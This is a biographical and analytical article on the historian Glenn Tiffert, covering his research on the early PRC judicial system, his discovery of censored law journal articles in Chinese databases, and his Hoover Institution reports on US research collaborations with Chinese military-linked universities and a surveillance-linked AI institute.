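# Glenn Tiffert: from the history of Chinese law to research security at the Hoover Institution

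## Training, teaching and research on China's courts

Glenn Tiffert is a historian of modern China and a distinguished research fellow at the Hoover Institution, a public policy institute at Stanford University. He trained as a specialist in the legal system of the People's Republic of China (PRC). Since moving to Hoover, he has turned increasingly to policy questions about Chinese influence abroad and the risks that foreign universities and laboratories run when they work with partners in the PRC. Stanford University's *Glenn Tiffert* lists him as a distinguished research fellow for 2025–26, with directed reading courses in international policy and East Asian studies.

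The policy work uses four specialised terms. Sharp power is foreign influence that works by covert, coercive or corrupting means, as opposed to open diplomacy and persuasion. Research security means protecting research from theft, foreign government interference and breaches of research integrity. Technology transfer is the movement of technical knowledge from one organisation or country to another, whether by legal means such as licensing or illegal ones such as stealing designs. Military-civil fusion is the PRC policy of making civilian research and industry serve the military, and vice versa. A foreign scientist who works with a civilian laboratory in China may therefore be helping the country's armed forces without knowing it.

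### Posts and titles

Tiffert came to Chinese history through law. In his doctoral dissertation, *Judging Revolution: Beijing and the Birth of the PRC Judicial System (1906–1958)* (Tiffert 2015), he credits his interest in the early PRC courts to Jerome Cohen, his adviser at New York University Law School, who had written a standard work on the PRC's criminal process in the 1960s. Tiffert submitted the dissertation in the summer of 2015 for his PhD in history at the University of California, Berkeley.

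He has taught at Berkeley, Harvard and UCLA, according to Sunnylands' page *Dr. Glenn Tiffert*, which gives no years for those posts. From 2015 to 2017 he was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Michigan's Lieberthal-Rogel Center for Chinese Studies and held faculty appointments at the university in history and in Asian languages and cultures.

By July 2018 he was at Hoover, where his first project dealt with Chinese censorship of online sources, including law journals. He began as a visiting fellow and still held that title in October 2020, when he published an article in the *Journal of Democracy*. By 9 January 2022 he was a research fellow, the title he has in The Wire China's interview *Jeff Stoff and Glenn Tiffert* (2022).

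Tiffert was a research fellow in March 2023, according to *Glenn Tiffert*, a witness biography from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Falling Walls, a science forum in Berlin, lists him in its entry *Glenn Tiffert* as a 2023 speaker and a distinguished research fellow, but it may have updated the text afterwards. He was probably promoted later in 2023, though the record does not confirm the date.

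### What the Party inherited

China's modern courts go back to a 1906 edict, issued late in the Qing dynasty. The Republic that replaced the dynasty in 1912 built on them. The Nationalist party, or Guomindang, ran the Republic from 1928 until it lost the mainland to the CCP in 1949. The CCP made destroying Nationalist law part of its programme. Three of the eight peace terms that Mao Zedong proposed in January 1949 concerned law. A month later, the CCP's Central Committee ordered the abolition of the Six Codes, the Nationalists' main body of statutes.

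Historians in China and abroad mostly accepted the Party's account, in which the CCP abolished the old law by decree and purged the people who had applied it. It then filled the gap with Soviet models and practices from its base areas, the rural territories it had governed before 1949. Some Western scholars doubted that much had filled the gap. Stanley Lubman wrote that for thirty years the PRC's courts existed "in form but not in substance". Tiffert answers with official statistics showing that the courts heard nearly 25 million cases between 1950 and 1965.

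His own work on the subject began well before the dissertation. Legal History Blog's *Tiffert on The Chinese Judge, 1907-1949* (2011) announced a study of how Republican China recruited, selected and trained its judges. Tiffert (2013), in *An Irresistible Inheritance*, then counted the courts to establish what there was to abolish. In 1926 China had 1,950 basic-level judicial institutions. Only 89 were modern courts; in 1,800 others the county magistrate judged cases alongside his other duties, much as he had under the emperors. The Nationalists expanded the system unevenly. By the late 1930s local courts covered, at least nominally, every county in Guangdong, in the rich south, but 11.5 percent of counties in Hebei, the province around Beijing.

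Given these numbers, the CCP may have favoured mediation and hastily trained judges in its early years partly because it had very few courts and hardly anyone to staff them. Tiffert wants this explanation considered alongside ideology. He is rightly wary of his own figures, since the Nationalist justice ministry went on claiming twenty-one courts in Hebei after the Japanese army had occupied the province.

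### A closed court with 455 new cases

The dissertation centres on a close study of the Beijing Municipal People's Court, which the CCP made out of the city's Nationalist courts in 1949. If the revolution was a clean break in law, the break should be easiest to see here, because the Party planned this takeover with unusual care and purged Beijing's courts faster than those of Shanghai, Tianjin or Wuhan.

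The preparations started inside the court building, where an underground Party branch of about thirteen people reported on the politics of court staff and made sure that nobody destroyed the archives. The president of the local court, Wu Yuheng, was secretly helping the CCP and hid one of its most wanted operatives in his living quarters there. On 5 February 1949, two days after the Communist army paraded into the city, eight cadres (Party officials) under a judge named Wang Feiran arrived to take charge. The next day Wang told about a thousand employees of nine judicial bodies that he was dismissing them all. On 18 March the new authorities destroyed the old courts' official seals in a ceremony on the tennis courts behind the building. One witness remembered that they used hammers, and another that they used acid. The People's Court opened the same day.

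Tiffert found that the court kept working during the six weeks between the takeover and the reopening, which most accounts, relying on official statements, treat as a closure. His evidence came from the Beijing Municipal Archive, in a file of judicial statistics that the city government's research office compiled in July 1949. The court took in 455 new cases in those weeks, 235 civil and 220 criminal, and closed 222 of them. Zhang Sizhi, a law student who had joined the takeover and later became a well-known defence lawyer, also remembered the court as working. Another student, Fan Ping, recalled a postal worker and his wife who came in for a divorce and would not be talked out of it. The court had no seal and no procedures, so Fan wrote out a decree, got Wang's approval and signed it himself. He admitted he had no idea whether it was valid.

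The dismissals were also less final than they sounded. Many of the old employees kept coming to work, because they needed the pay and the Party had nobody to replace them. Some Nationalist judges went on deciding cases while a cadre watched. In March the Central Committee rebuked the Beijing authorities for leniency towards the old personnel and insisted that the Party did "not depend on them". Yet the new court appointed a few of the former judges as alternate judges, who could try cases again. Of the roughly 385 people it had inherited from the Nationalist local court, 137 were still there on 1 April, all on probation, and 82 remained by the middle of August.

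The figures are good evidence that the claimed closure did not happen, since they come from internal records and contradict the official story. They also show that the Party could not at first run a city court without the people it had publicly dismissed. But four-fifths of those people were gone within about six months, so on staffing alone, a defender of the received view could reply that the purge worked, only more slowly than announced. Caseload figures also don't show which law guided the judges' thinking. Individual judgments might, but Tiffert uses them sparingly because the archives had opened few of them and the available sample leaned heavily towards marriage and divorce.

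### What survived the purge

Tiffert's larger argument therefore rests on what the CCP's own jurists brought with them. In the base areas they had borrowed from Nationalist law for more than a decade, attacked it in a 1943 purge, and returned to it in 1948. That year the Party's government in North China took up the idea of the rule of law and proposed to adopt revised Nationalist codes. Two of the drafters of the PRC's 1950 outline criminal law had been law professors under the Republic. One former law student recalled a Shanghai judge who kept the Six Codes in a desk drawer because the new state had given him nothing to replace them.

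Tiffert also points to the Party's repeated campaigns against the "old law standpoint", which would have been unnecessary if the old law had really disappeared. But by his own account, people used the phrase to attack rivals in factional fights, so the number accused of holding the standpoint is a poor guide to how many actually held it.

Much about the court did change. It charged no fees, did without lawyers, and used panels for cases that a single judge would usually have heard before. From June 1949 it also housed a military law office that handled counterrevolution, espionage and other grave charges. Defendants there had no lawyer and could not appeal. On the day it opened, the office convicted five people as Nationalist spies, and they were executed the same day. Tiffert likens the office to the special tribunals that the Nationalists had used against Communists the year before.

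Tiffert judges the courts' ordinary work more favorably. By the mid-1950s Beijing had about eight times as many judges as the old local court, and criminal cases made up 30 percent of those they tried, against 58 percent in Hebei's Nationalist courts. He concludes that the PRC's courts "truly were serving the people". But this compares a city with a province, and in Hebei itself the criminal share under the PRC was about 43 percent. The share probably did fall under the PRC, but by less than his comparison suggests.

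### The 1954 constitution and the rule of law

The PRC's first constitution also relied on borrowing, and it was later set aside and then revived. In his 2009 chapter *Epistrophy*, Tiffert compares reading Chinese law without the 1950s to reading the American Constitution without *The Federalist Papers* or *Marbury v. Madison*. Drafting was already under way in December 1948, when senior CCP jurists met to review progress and decide what form of state the text should describe. The following June the Party set up ten study groups on constitutional and other law, and placed prominent Republican jurists in them alongside its own cadres. A provisional Common Program served until 1954. Deng Xiaoping and Peng Zhen were among the leaders who closely supervised the final text, and its Article 78 made the courts "independent, subject only to the law".

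The constitutions of 1975 and 1978 dropped that promise. Deng and Peng also oversaw the 1982 constitution, which was based on the 1954 text and restored the promise in a narrower form. It protects courts from interference by administrative organs, public organisations and individuals, but does not name the Party among them.

In mid-1948 a yearbook for Nationalist trainee judges carried an inscription by Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, that read "Rule the country by law." In 1979, three years after Mao's death, the same Chinese phrase, which can mean rule *by* law or rule *of* law, became a slogan of legal reform in the PRC. That September the Central Committee issued Document 64, which endorsed "socialist rule of law" for the first time and ended the practice of having Party committees approve court decisions.

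A matching slogan proves little by itself, and Tiffert notes that the words already occur in the *Han Feizi*, a philosophical text more than two thousand years old. There is better evidence, in people's careers and in legal drafts, that reformers could move fast after Mao because they were resuming work that many of them had been punished for. Wang Feiran, whom the Party had removed from the bench in 1958 and sent to work in a library, had his name cleared in 1979 and helped to rebuild the city's legal system. The 1979 criminal law was the thirty-third draft of a project that had gone through its first twenty-two revisions between 1954 and 1957.

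In 1949 the Party suppressed this history because it did not want to acknowledge any debt to the regime it had just overthrown. The *People's Daily* even printed that the Six Codes had never existed in the areas under CCP control. The motive reversed once the Party had adopted the rule of law, with "Chinese characteristics", as its own achievement. It then needed a history that traced the rule of law through revolutionary heroes and left out the Republic. Tiffert adds that foreign scholars who rely on Chinese publications repeat these omissions without noticing.

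Tiffert's planned book presenting this argument to a wider public does not seem to have been published. The Hoover Institution announced it as forthcoming, also under the title *Judging Revolution*, when he was a visiting fellow. PolicyEd's *Glenn Tiffert*, written after his promotion to research fellow, still lists it as his "current book project". Stanford University's list of his publications contains only five journal pieces from 2019 and 2020, but it also omits his Hoover reports, so it is weak evidence that the book never appeared. For now, the dissertation is the fullest version of the argument available. Its research would be hard to repeat because Chinese authorities have since barred scholars from some of the internal documents it draws on.

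## The missing law journal articles and his turn to Chinese influence abroad

At a panel in November 2024, Tiffert dated his change of subject to about 2009, six years before he finished his dissertation. He said he came to the field because changes on the Chinese side were affecting his own research, as well as other researchers' choices and the safety of scholars and students (*Critical Issues in the US-China Science and Technology Relationship*, Hoover Institution, 2024).

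Other people working in China noticed the change at about the same time. Graeme Smith, an Australian National University scholar who did fieldwork in rural China, found officials more watchful as the 2008 Beijing Olympics approached, and spent a weekend that year under guard in his hotel. About a decade later, people who study the 1950s were under pressure too. Smith tells of Dayton Lekner, a doctoral student who went to a Shanghai police station to register his address. Three officers questioned him for three hours about his interviews with elderly survivors of one of Mao's campaigns. Tiffert blamed the Party's drive against "historical nihilism", its name for history that reflects badly on it, and called this "the black cloud over historical research in China".

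His own best evidence came from his old photocopies of 1950s journal articles. According to Smith, Tiffert was about to throw them out because his university library was paying a good deal for databases that were supposed to contain the articles. On a hunch, he checked the databases first and found that some of the articles were missing.

### Sixty-three articles

Tiffert published the results in the *American Historical Review* in 2019 as "Peering down the Memory Hole". The title refers to the chute used to destroy inconvenient documents in George Orwell's *1984*. He compared the printed issues of *Political-Legal Research* and *Law Science*, the PRC's dominant academic law journals in the 1950s, with their online versions.

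According to *China's Cover-Up*, the History News Network's excerpt from a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Tiffert checked the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), which is connected to Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the National Social Sciences Database, which the Chinese government sponsors. Both databases lacked the same 63 articles from 1956 to 1958. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, a website on new legal scholarship, writes that the missing articles made up more than 8 percent of the articles and 11 percent of the pages. They were longer than average, and many were the lead articles in their issues.

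At a hearing in December 2017, Tiffert showed legislators one of the worst cases, a journal issue whose online version was missing 30 of its 72 pages, including the first nine articles. The hearing is printed as the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *The Long Arm of China* (2018).

During these three years, Mao first encouraged people to speak up about the Party's failings in the Hundred Flowers Movement, and legal scholars did. In the Anti-Rightist Campaign that followed, the Party labelled more than half a million people "rightists", most of whom endured two decades of persecution. The printed journals cover both periods. In the earlier articles, scholars argue about judicial independence, the presumption of innocence and whether law stands above politics and class. They also debate the "heritability" of law, meaning whether a socialist state could adopt law from the regime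 it had replaced, a question close to that of Tiffert's dissertation. Later articles denounce these ideas and anyone who had sympathised with them.

The censors almost always deleted articles by scholars who had been open to Western influence and later fell out of favor with the Party. They also seemed to target phrases such as "rule of law" and "rightist elements". They cut Yang Zhaolong's work most heavily, according to beSpacific's *On The Fragility of Our Knowledge Base*, which reprints a summary from JSTOR Daily. Yang had promoted ideas connected with the rule of law. The Party branded him a counterrevolutionary, and he spent twelve years in prison. The deletions removed his arguments from the online record, along with much of the evidence of what happened to people like him.

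Tiffert found bigger gaps in other journals. *Studies in Law* was missing 87 percent of its pages for 1978 and 1979, when the PRC began to rebuild its legal system after Mao. *People's Judicature*, the official publication of the courts, was missing entire issues. The Lieberthal-Rogel Center for Chinese Studies' abstract for his Michigan talk, *History, Law, and Censorship in Digital China*, mentions hundreds of omitted articles. These larger gaps are weaker evidence of censorship, since a missing issue may never have been scanned. The 63 articles, however, had long been available in both databases before they vanished.

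### How a gap stays hidden

The online tables of contents did not show that anything was missing. One database displayed page numbers, so a careful reader might have noticed a jump in the sequence, but the other left them out. Checking the print editions was also hard, because few libraries outside the PRC own complete runs of the two journals, and those that do often keep the fragile volumes in off-site storage.

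Tiffert's wider argument starts from a weakness of central databases. The company that runs one can change what every subscriber sees by editing a single file, and can restore the file later if the Party's line shifts, whereas a censor of printed journals has to find the copies. The study's abstract, which the blogger ayjay reproduced in *two quotations on memory holes, present and future*, describes such manipulation as "scalable, difficult to detect" and corrosive of trust.

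In August 2017, while Tiffert was preparing the study, Cambridge University Press admitted that it had blocked some 300 articles and reviews in *The China Quarterly*, though only for readers in China. A Chinese regulator had threatened to cut off all the press's journals there. Academics protested, and the press soon restored the articles, as Pomfret recounts in *China’s odious manipulation of history is infecting the West* (2017). The law journal deletions, by contrast, affected subscribers everywhere, and they drew no protests because nobody had announced them.

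Tiffert also used machine learning, software that picks up patterns from examples, to work out how the censors chose which articles to remove. He then tested whether a program could reproduce their choices, and reported a 95 percent success rate. Since the censors removed only about 8 percent of the articles, a program that removed nothing would match their decisions about 92 percent of the time. The 95 percent is therefore a modest result if it measures overall agreement, but a strong one if it is the share of censored articles that the program caught. Tushnet's description of a program good at "targeting the disfavored articles" suggests the second, but she does not say how he calculated the figure.

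The experiment was small. It covered two law journals from a few years of the 1950s, whose fairly stable vocabulary of political abuse probably makes them easier to sort than current writing on many subjects. Tiffert's warning that algorithms threaten "the foundations of all empirically grounded disciplines" goes well beyond what this test shows. His narrower point is better supported. The tools he built to study censorship could also help a censor work faster, as he told Congress.

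His proposals were mostly for libraries and their suppliers. He wanted suppliers to disclose omissions and changes, and libraries to demand uncensored collections on servers that censors could not reach. Copyright is an obstacle to the simpler fix of having an American library scan its own paper copies and post them online. US law protects foreign works with restored copyrights for 95 years from publication, so protection for these journals lasts into the early 2050s. The Chinese government could claim the rights itself or pressure whoever holds them.

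Tushnet thought that Tiffert gave up too easily here. He discussed a narrow exception for libraries but left out fair use, the broader American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. She thought fair use clearly protects a database that lets people search all the articles and see short extracts, and probably protects full access to the censored ones. She accepted his findings, and her criticism makes his proposals more practical. But she acknowledged that fear of a copyright claim may deter a university that also hopes to recruit students from China.

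### Who removed the articles

Tiffert could prove that the articles were missing, and that their authors and subjects had much in common. But he had no document ordering their removal and no account from anyone who had carried it out, and he was not sure when it had happened. Neither of the two databases responded to requests for comment from the *Financial Times*, Bland reported in *China rewrites history with new censorship drive* (2017).

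Tiffert nevertheless attributes the deletions to the Chinese government and its censors. The best evidence for this is that two separate services lost exactly the same articles. Editors removing articles out of caution, and working independently, would be unlikely to choose identical lists. But one service may have copied the other's files, or both may have received them from the same supplier, so the match suggests a single decision but doesn't show who made it.

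Cautious employees could have made that decision without an order. At the same 2017 hearing, Sophie Richardson of Human Rights Watch said that Chinese and foreign companies had censored subjects before any Chinese authority asked them to. If the employees did the same, the Party would still be responsible for a system in which people guess what it wants removed. But the deletions would be less planned than Tiffert implied when he told Congress that the CCP was working to "engineer a pliable version of the past".

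He is more persuasive about the Party's motive, though he is inferring here too. The Party now claims the rule of law as its own achievement, so it has reason to hide that it imprisoned people in the 1950s for recommending it. This fits what his earlier research on the courts showed about the Party's official legal history. Tushnet found it striking that the PRC had spent resources on such an obscure part of legal history.

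### Congress, December 2017

The Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), which monitors human rights and the rule of law in China, held the hearing. Senator Marco Rubio chaired the commission at the time. Tiffert, by then at Hoover, focused his opening statement on the law journals.

He told the commission that Western universities were making the censors' work easier. To save money, many were getting rid of old volumes and relying on online suppliers, which are open to commercial pressure and may not share a library's standards. Foreign scholars who used the censored sources in good faith could end up spreading the Party's version of events. But he said the censorship was "directed foremost at controlling China's sense of itself".

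The senators also asked him whether China had intervened directly in American elections, as Russia had. He said he was not sure that any evidence showed it. He thought money set China apart from the Soviet Union, because China could make donations and pay for Confucius Institutes, centres for language and culture on foreign campuses. He said the institutes closed out discussion of certain topics. Much of this activity was legal, and he said China was "appealing to wallets" more than to hearts and minds.

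He had not faced any pressure inside the United States, though both he and the people he interviewed had in China. He described his Chinese students as thoughtful and even open-minded. He saw self-censorship by teachers as the danger on American campuses. With tenure in decline, he argued, younger academics avoided controversy because they doubted that their universities would stand by them if a few students complained. This is plausible, but he offered no figures for it, and it has much less evidence behind it than his page-by-page comparison of the journals.

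Tiffert mainly advised the United States to "harden our own institutions", especially universities and the media, and to reinvest in them. He wanted Americans to know more about how Chinese influence operations work. He also agreed with Rubio that members of Congress and their staff should get a briefing before they accept trips sponsored by Chinese organisations, so that they understand why they have been invited, but he did not ask for a ban on the trips.

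At Hoover he continued the technical work for a time. According to a Hoover Institution note from his years as a visiting fellow, he was developing machine learning tools to analyse censorship and advising the federal government. The memory hole study had treated China as one example of what a determined censor could do. The title of his 2020 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, "The Authoritarian Assault on Knowledge", referred to authoritarian governments and knowledge in general.

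### From censored archives to dependence on Chinese talent

In March 2023, Tiffert appeared before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which is separate from the CECC. He was by then co-chair of Hoover's project on China's Global Sharp Power. His evidence no longer included the law journals, and his written statement covered universities, publishing and the news media around the world.

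Tiffert still wrote about censored sources in *China's Global Influence and Interference Activities* (2023), where he noted that CNKI was still removing articles and that whole categories of cases had disappeared from China Judgments Online, a public database of court decisions. CNKI had also announced that it would suspend downloads of dissertations, patents, statistics and conference papers from 1 April. He suspected that the authorities wanted to stop foreign researchers from mining this material for evidence of censorship and technology transfer, but he called this speculation. The California Digital Library, which serves the University of California, told its users that the reason was a government audit of the platform. Access was reportedly back by April 2024.

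He had also found censorship in books and journals that Western and Chinese academic presses publish jointly. Final layout often takes place in China, where it is cheaper, and partners there had altered text or dropped entire articles at the last minute without asking. An American journal that prints maps with the PRC's official borders gives Beijing something to cite for its territorial claims, but one that refuses may lose its Chinese co-authors, who could be punished at home.

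Some of the threats he described were to people. Students from the PRC had reported classmates to Chinese consulates for their opinions, and Hong Kong's 2020 National Security Law is written to apply anywhere in the world. But he wrote that it was "simply wrong" to blame consulates and official student associations alone for the intimidation, since some students acted out of opportunism or habits learned at home. Hong Kong had not yet used its law against teaching in American classrooms, although he believed it was already discouraging people from speaking freely.

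Tiffert thought China's attempts to influence the media were mostly failing, at least in rich democracies. If the aim was to make American reporting friendlier, the effort was "an abject failure", and China's fake social media accounts attracted very little attention from real people. He was more worried about developing countries, where China gives away equipment and news services and trains journalists by the hundreds. But he noted that African audiences with a choice tended to prefer local channels or CNN to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

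The largest change from 2017 was his attention to how much American science depends on China. In 2022, 30 percent of US international scientific research collaborations included a partner in the PRC, more than Britain and Germany, the next two countries, combined. Students from the PRC earned 13.4 percent of American doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in 2021–22, and about 80 percent of such graduates say they want to stay in the United States. Tiffert called this "a generally positive story" but also a supply chain risk, because a sudden break like the one with Russia in 2022 would throw US research into crisis. He considered this dependence far more consequential than the Confucius Institutes, which had received most of the attention.

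His eight recommendations follow from the view that China owed most of its gains to Western neglect. He argued that bans alone would not work and that the United States had to offer alternatives. He asked states to pay for Chinese language and culture teaching to replace the closed Confucius Institutes, and asked both states and the federal government to train more Americans in STEM. He said governments that barred researchers from foreign talent programmes, which pay scientists to work with or for another country, should provide more money at home to make up for the lost opportunities. He also recommended that universities teach all new international students about free inquiry and give anyone facing intimidation a formal way to get help, and that Congress confirm ambassadors faster.

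The other three dealt with oversight. He wanted Congress to put more money into enforcing the law that makes universities report foreign gifts and contracts of $250,000 or more. He wanted the executive branch to issue rules and guidance faster under National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, a 2021 directive on the security of federally funded research. He also asked for permanent funding for an organisation, proposed in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, that would help universities judge the risks of working with foreign partners.

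None of the eight mentions the censored databases, and most would do nothing to restore a missing article. The proposed organisation comes closest to addressing the problem, because Tiffert wanted it to cover the humanities and social sciences as well as STEM, which would have included historians and their sources.

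## Hoover's sharp power project and its two reports on research collaboration

When Tiffert testified in March 2023, he had been helping to run China's Global Sharp Power (CGSP) for nearly three years. The project grew out of a 2018 report, *Chinese Influence & American Interests*, on how the PRC tries to sway American governments, universities, think tanks and news media. Larry Diamond, a political scientist at Hoover, edited the report with Orville Schell of the Asia Society, and a group of China specialists spent more than a year on it. Tiffert seems to have taken part, since he recalled in a Hoover Institution interview from early 2024 that "when we finished it" they saw how much work remained.

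One reviewer, in Axios' *The growing international influence of China's Communist Party* (2018), found the report balanced and timely but called the word "Chinese" in its title "a dangerous conflation", because the operations were the Communist Party's. Diamond and Schell titled the revised edition *China's Influence & American Interests*, which names a state instead of a people, but not the Party.

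In July 2020 Tiffert managed CGSP and a Hoover project on Taiwan, and Diamond chaired both. By December 2021 Tiffert was CGSP's executive director, and he later joined Diamond as co-chair. CGSP is now part of Hoover's Program on the US, China, and the World, which lists the project's older reports among its own and sends out its weekly newsletter on sharp power.

CGSP worked on malign influence, critical technologies and research security. On malign influence, it spent eighteen months working with civil society partners from more than two dozen countries to document China's use of sharp power in sub-Saharan Africa. On technology, it contributed to Hoover studies of artificial intelligence, digital currencies and semiconductors. In early 2024 Tiffert was also preparing a study of how China came to dominate the battery market. He was doing so partly because better batteries let military drones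 fly further and carry more. His work on research security took him to thirteen countries in a single year and had already produced two reports, *Global Engagement* and *Eyes Wide Open*.

### Seven universities and 254 papers

Tiffert met Jeffrey Stoff, his co-author on both reports, through his work on censorship. When he began telling universities about that work, an acquaintance said he should meet Stoff, a Chinese-language linguist and analyst at the US Department of Defense. Stoff had found that the department was paying for unclassified research by Americans who also worked with institutions in China's defence industry, as he told David Barboza of The Wire China in January 2022. The two then set out to measure how common this was.

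Their survey is the first chapter of *Global Engagement*, which Tiffert edited and Hoover published on 30 July 2020. It covers the seven universities often called the Seven Sons of National Defence: Beihang University, the Beijing Institute of Technology, two universities in Harbin, two in Nanjing, and Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an.

Murphy (2024) explains in *The Seven Sons of National Defense* that the Seven Sons universities are hard to classify. They publish widely in open journals, but they answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the defence industry, rather than the Ministry of Education. The industry ministry funds them and helps appoint their leaders, and a disproportionate number of their graduates join defence contractors.

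Stoff and Tiffert searched for scientific and engineering articles, in English and Chinese, dated from 1 January 2013 to 31 March 2019, that researchers at these universities had written with colleagues in the United States. NTD, a broadcaster hostile to the CCP, reported in *Report Finds 250 US Collaborations with Chinese Military-Tied Researchers* (2020) that they used a Chinese state-backed database and found 254 papers involving 115 American universities and government-backed laboratories. Several US Department of Energy national laboratories had published with six of the seven universities.

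They also looked into the Chinese co-authors' backgrounds. Some appeared to have worked on classified weapons programmes, and some had links to the telecommunications company Huawei. Others had left defence work off their CVs or given their laboratories harmless-sounding English names, so that a "national defense key laboratory" became a "state key laboratory".

*Eyes Wide Open* (Stoff and Tiffert 2021) gives an example of how to trace such a name. Two Chinese articles listed authors at a Key Laboratory of Science and Technology on Aerospace Flight Dynamics without naming the institution that ran it. Further searching showed that Northwestern Polytechnical had set it up with the Beijing Aerospace Control Center. An American who checked only the English byline would have missed the connection.

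The 254 papers are almost certainly a small part of the total. Murphy, using a different database, found that Beihang alone had published more than 35,000 English-language papers without outside authors in about a decade. At least a tenth of each university's papers had foreign co-authors, so Beihang must have produced at least 4,000 such papers. The true number is probably much higher, since Beihang also wrote many papers with other Chinese institutions and had some of the strongest international ties of the seven universities. The United States was the seven's leading foreign partner. The survey is therefore a list of cases to examine, but a poor measure of the amount of collaboration.

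### Legal collaborations that may still do harm

Stoff and Tiffert did not accuse the American researchers of breaking the law, according to Technology Times, a Pakistani outlet that reposted a Eurasian Times story. They argued that it was against the national interest to help China's military develop, even through unclassified research that anyone could eventually read.

They had good reason to look beyond the law: it did not cover all seven universities. The Commerce Department's Entity List, the main American export blacklist, requires a licence to send specified goods or technology to the organisations on it. Soon after the report appeared, the journalist John Pomfret pointed out that four of the seven were on the list, which left three off it. The US sanctioned one of the four, the Harbin Institute of Technology, only in 2020, over attempts to use American technology in missile programmes,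 according to the conservative Washington Free Beacon's *CCP Uses Harvard as 'Fertile Human Capital Recruiting Ground' to Further Military*.

In May 2020 the Commerce Department announced that it would add 33 Chinese companies and institutions to the list, 24 of them for helping to obtain items for China's military (Mark, 2020, *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Adding 33 Chinese Companies*). By December 2021 all seven universities were on the list, though five of them had come under a national defence commission as early as 1961. An American who checked the list during the years of the survey would have found at least three of the seven missing, and probably Harbin too, despite their decades-old military ties.

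A complete list would not have stopped most of these papers either, because export controls generally don't apply to open research. Stoff told Barboza that companies and universities rarely check a partner unless an export rule requires it. So a university could follow every rule and still know very little about the people its scientists worked with.

This shows a gap in the rules, but not how much damage the gap caused. Stoff and Tiffert wrote that American scholars "have been contributing directly to the PRC's military modernization", according to Taiwan News. But they did not establish whether any of the joint studies were directly relevant to weapons development, as Technology Times noted. The word "directly" is too strong because the evidence mostly concerns what the Chinese co-authors did elsewhere.

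Tiffert wrote the second chapter with Kevin Gamache, chief research security officer of the Texas A&M University System. They wanted universities to adopt operational security, which means working out what an adversary could learn from their activities and protecting that information in advance. Each university would have an office to review foreign partnerships and would use maturity modelling, which grades how thoroughly an organisation has made a procedure routine. They also proposed a government-sponsored body to share information with universities, similar to the later SECURE programme.

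Gamache's university system also hosts the Academic Security and Counter-Exploitation Program (ASCE), an association where university security and export control staff share ways to counter foreign influence. Its website presents *Global Engagement* with a link to a webinar, so the proposals reached the staff who would have to carry them out.

### Eyes Wide Open

In their second report, published in December 2021, Stoff and Tiffert asked whether American research was contributing to surveillance and human rights abuses in China. They studied one organisation, the Chinese Academy of Sciences Institute of Automation (CASIA), which does respected work on artificial intelligence and the brain. It also develops ways to recognise people by their faces, their irises and the way they walk.

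Stoff and Tiffert began by comparing CASIA's English and Chinese websites. The Chinese pages described police and military projects that the English ones left out. They then collected 493 articles by CASIA researchers, published between 2014 and 2020, from CNKI, one of the two databases that had lost the law journal articles. Texas A&M supplied records of another 744 English-language articles from the same years that linked CASIA with American institutions. They searched these for terms such as "gait recognition" and read a sample closely. They also investigated five companies that grew out of CASIA's research.

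The 744 articles involved 224 American institutions. Forty-eight of the articles, or about 6 percent, concerned surveillance or biometrics (the measurement of bodily features to identify people), while 289 credited funding from the US National Institutes of Health and dealt with medicine or neuroscience. Of the 493 CNKI articles, Stoff and Tiffert counted 19 that supported the police or surveillance and 72 whose authors or funders had defence ties.

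A 2019 paper illustrates the connection between American research and Chinese policing. Its authors included Tan Tieniu, a former director of CASIA, and a researcher at a US university. The paper, which would look ordinary to a computer scientist, describes software that follows pedestrians through a large network of cameras, recognises them from one camera to another and labels the video with up to 72 visual attributes.

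Stoff and Tiffert then looked at Tan's other posts. He ran a CASIA centre that, according to its Chinese website, serves "national public security" and has helped to start four companies. One of them, Vistek, names Tan as a key inventor. It sells software that records pedestrians' sex, age range, hair length and clothing colour, and says its products are used in Xinjiang, where China has interned at least a million Uighurs. Tan had also been a deputy director of Beijing's liaison office in Hong Kong since 2016, and the US Treasury sanctioned him in 2021 for his part in the crackdown there.

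The match between Tan's academic work and Vistek's products is worrying, and a university should want to know about it before its staff co-author papers with him. But it doesn't show that Vistek used anything from the 2019 paper, or what the American author contributed. Stoff and Tiffert did not assess the research technically, and they acknowledged that the articles they describe would not seem alarming out of context.

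The case for concern about the medical papers is weaker. Stoff told Barboza that more than 80 percent of those funded by the National Institutes of Health had links to CASIA's pattern recognition laboratory, which he said worked mainly on computer vision and surveillance. But many CASIA scientists list more than one affiliation, and Stoff and Tiffert found no direct evidence that the institute's brain-mapping centre took part in surveillance research. They still considered the centre a risk because the Chinese government can demand any CASIA employee's data.

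*Global Engagement* was mostly about American military strength, while *Eyes Wide Open* was about harm to people in China under police surveillance. University ethics boards seldom consider these people because the boards check how a study treats its own subjects, not what a partner may later do with the results. Stoff and Tiffert wanted the boards to investigate partners in authoritarian countries, find out where those partners got their biometric and genetic data, and consider how a government might misuse the work. Tiffert asked Barboza why American academics did not apply the standards they held at home to their partners abroad.

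They also recommended putting CASIA and its affiliated companies on the Entity List and denying federal money to scientists who work with institutions that support mass surveillance. Tiffert said he was not calling for "decoupling", a general break with Chinese science. He wanted universities to judge partners as investors judge emerging markets, recognizing that some are much riskier than others. Stoff said in the same interview that there was "no safe zone in China". If Stoff is right, careful checking can rule out the worst partners but can't make any partner in a sensitive field safe, and Tiffert's approach may differ less from decoupling in practice than he suggests.

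They did not name the 224 American institutions because, Tiffert said, names would distract from a problem that involved nearly every major American university. That is a fair reason, but leaving out the names makes their conclusions harder to check, since a university can't easily answer a claim if it doesn't know the claim is about its own paper. They did publish their search terms, so someone with access to the same database could reconstruct most of the list.

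### What co-authorship can and cannot show

Both reports rely on shared authorship, which is limited evidence of how researchers collaborate. Murphy describes several of the limits when he discusses his data on the seven universities. A list of authors doesn't show who led the work, or whether one side merely supplied labour or equipment. It gives an author's current employer but not where they trained, and the number of papers may be a poor guide to their quality. His data also left out everything published in Chinese, a gap that Stoff and Tiffert partly filled by searching Chinese sources. Neither report could capture secret work, which scientists don't publish, so a count of papers can miss the most sensitive collaborations, and it can also include many harmless ones.

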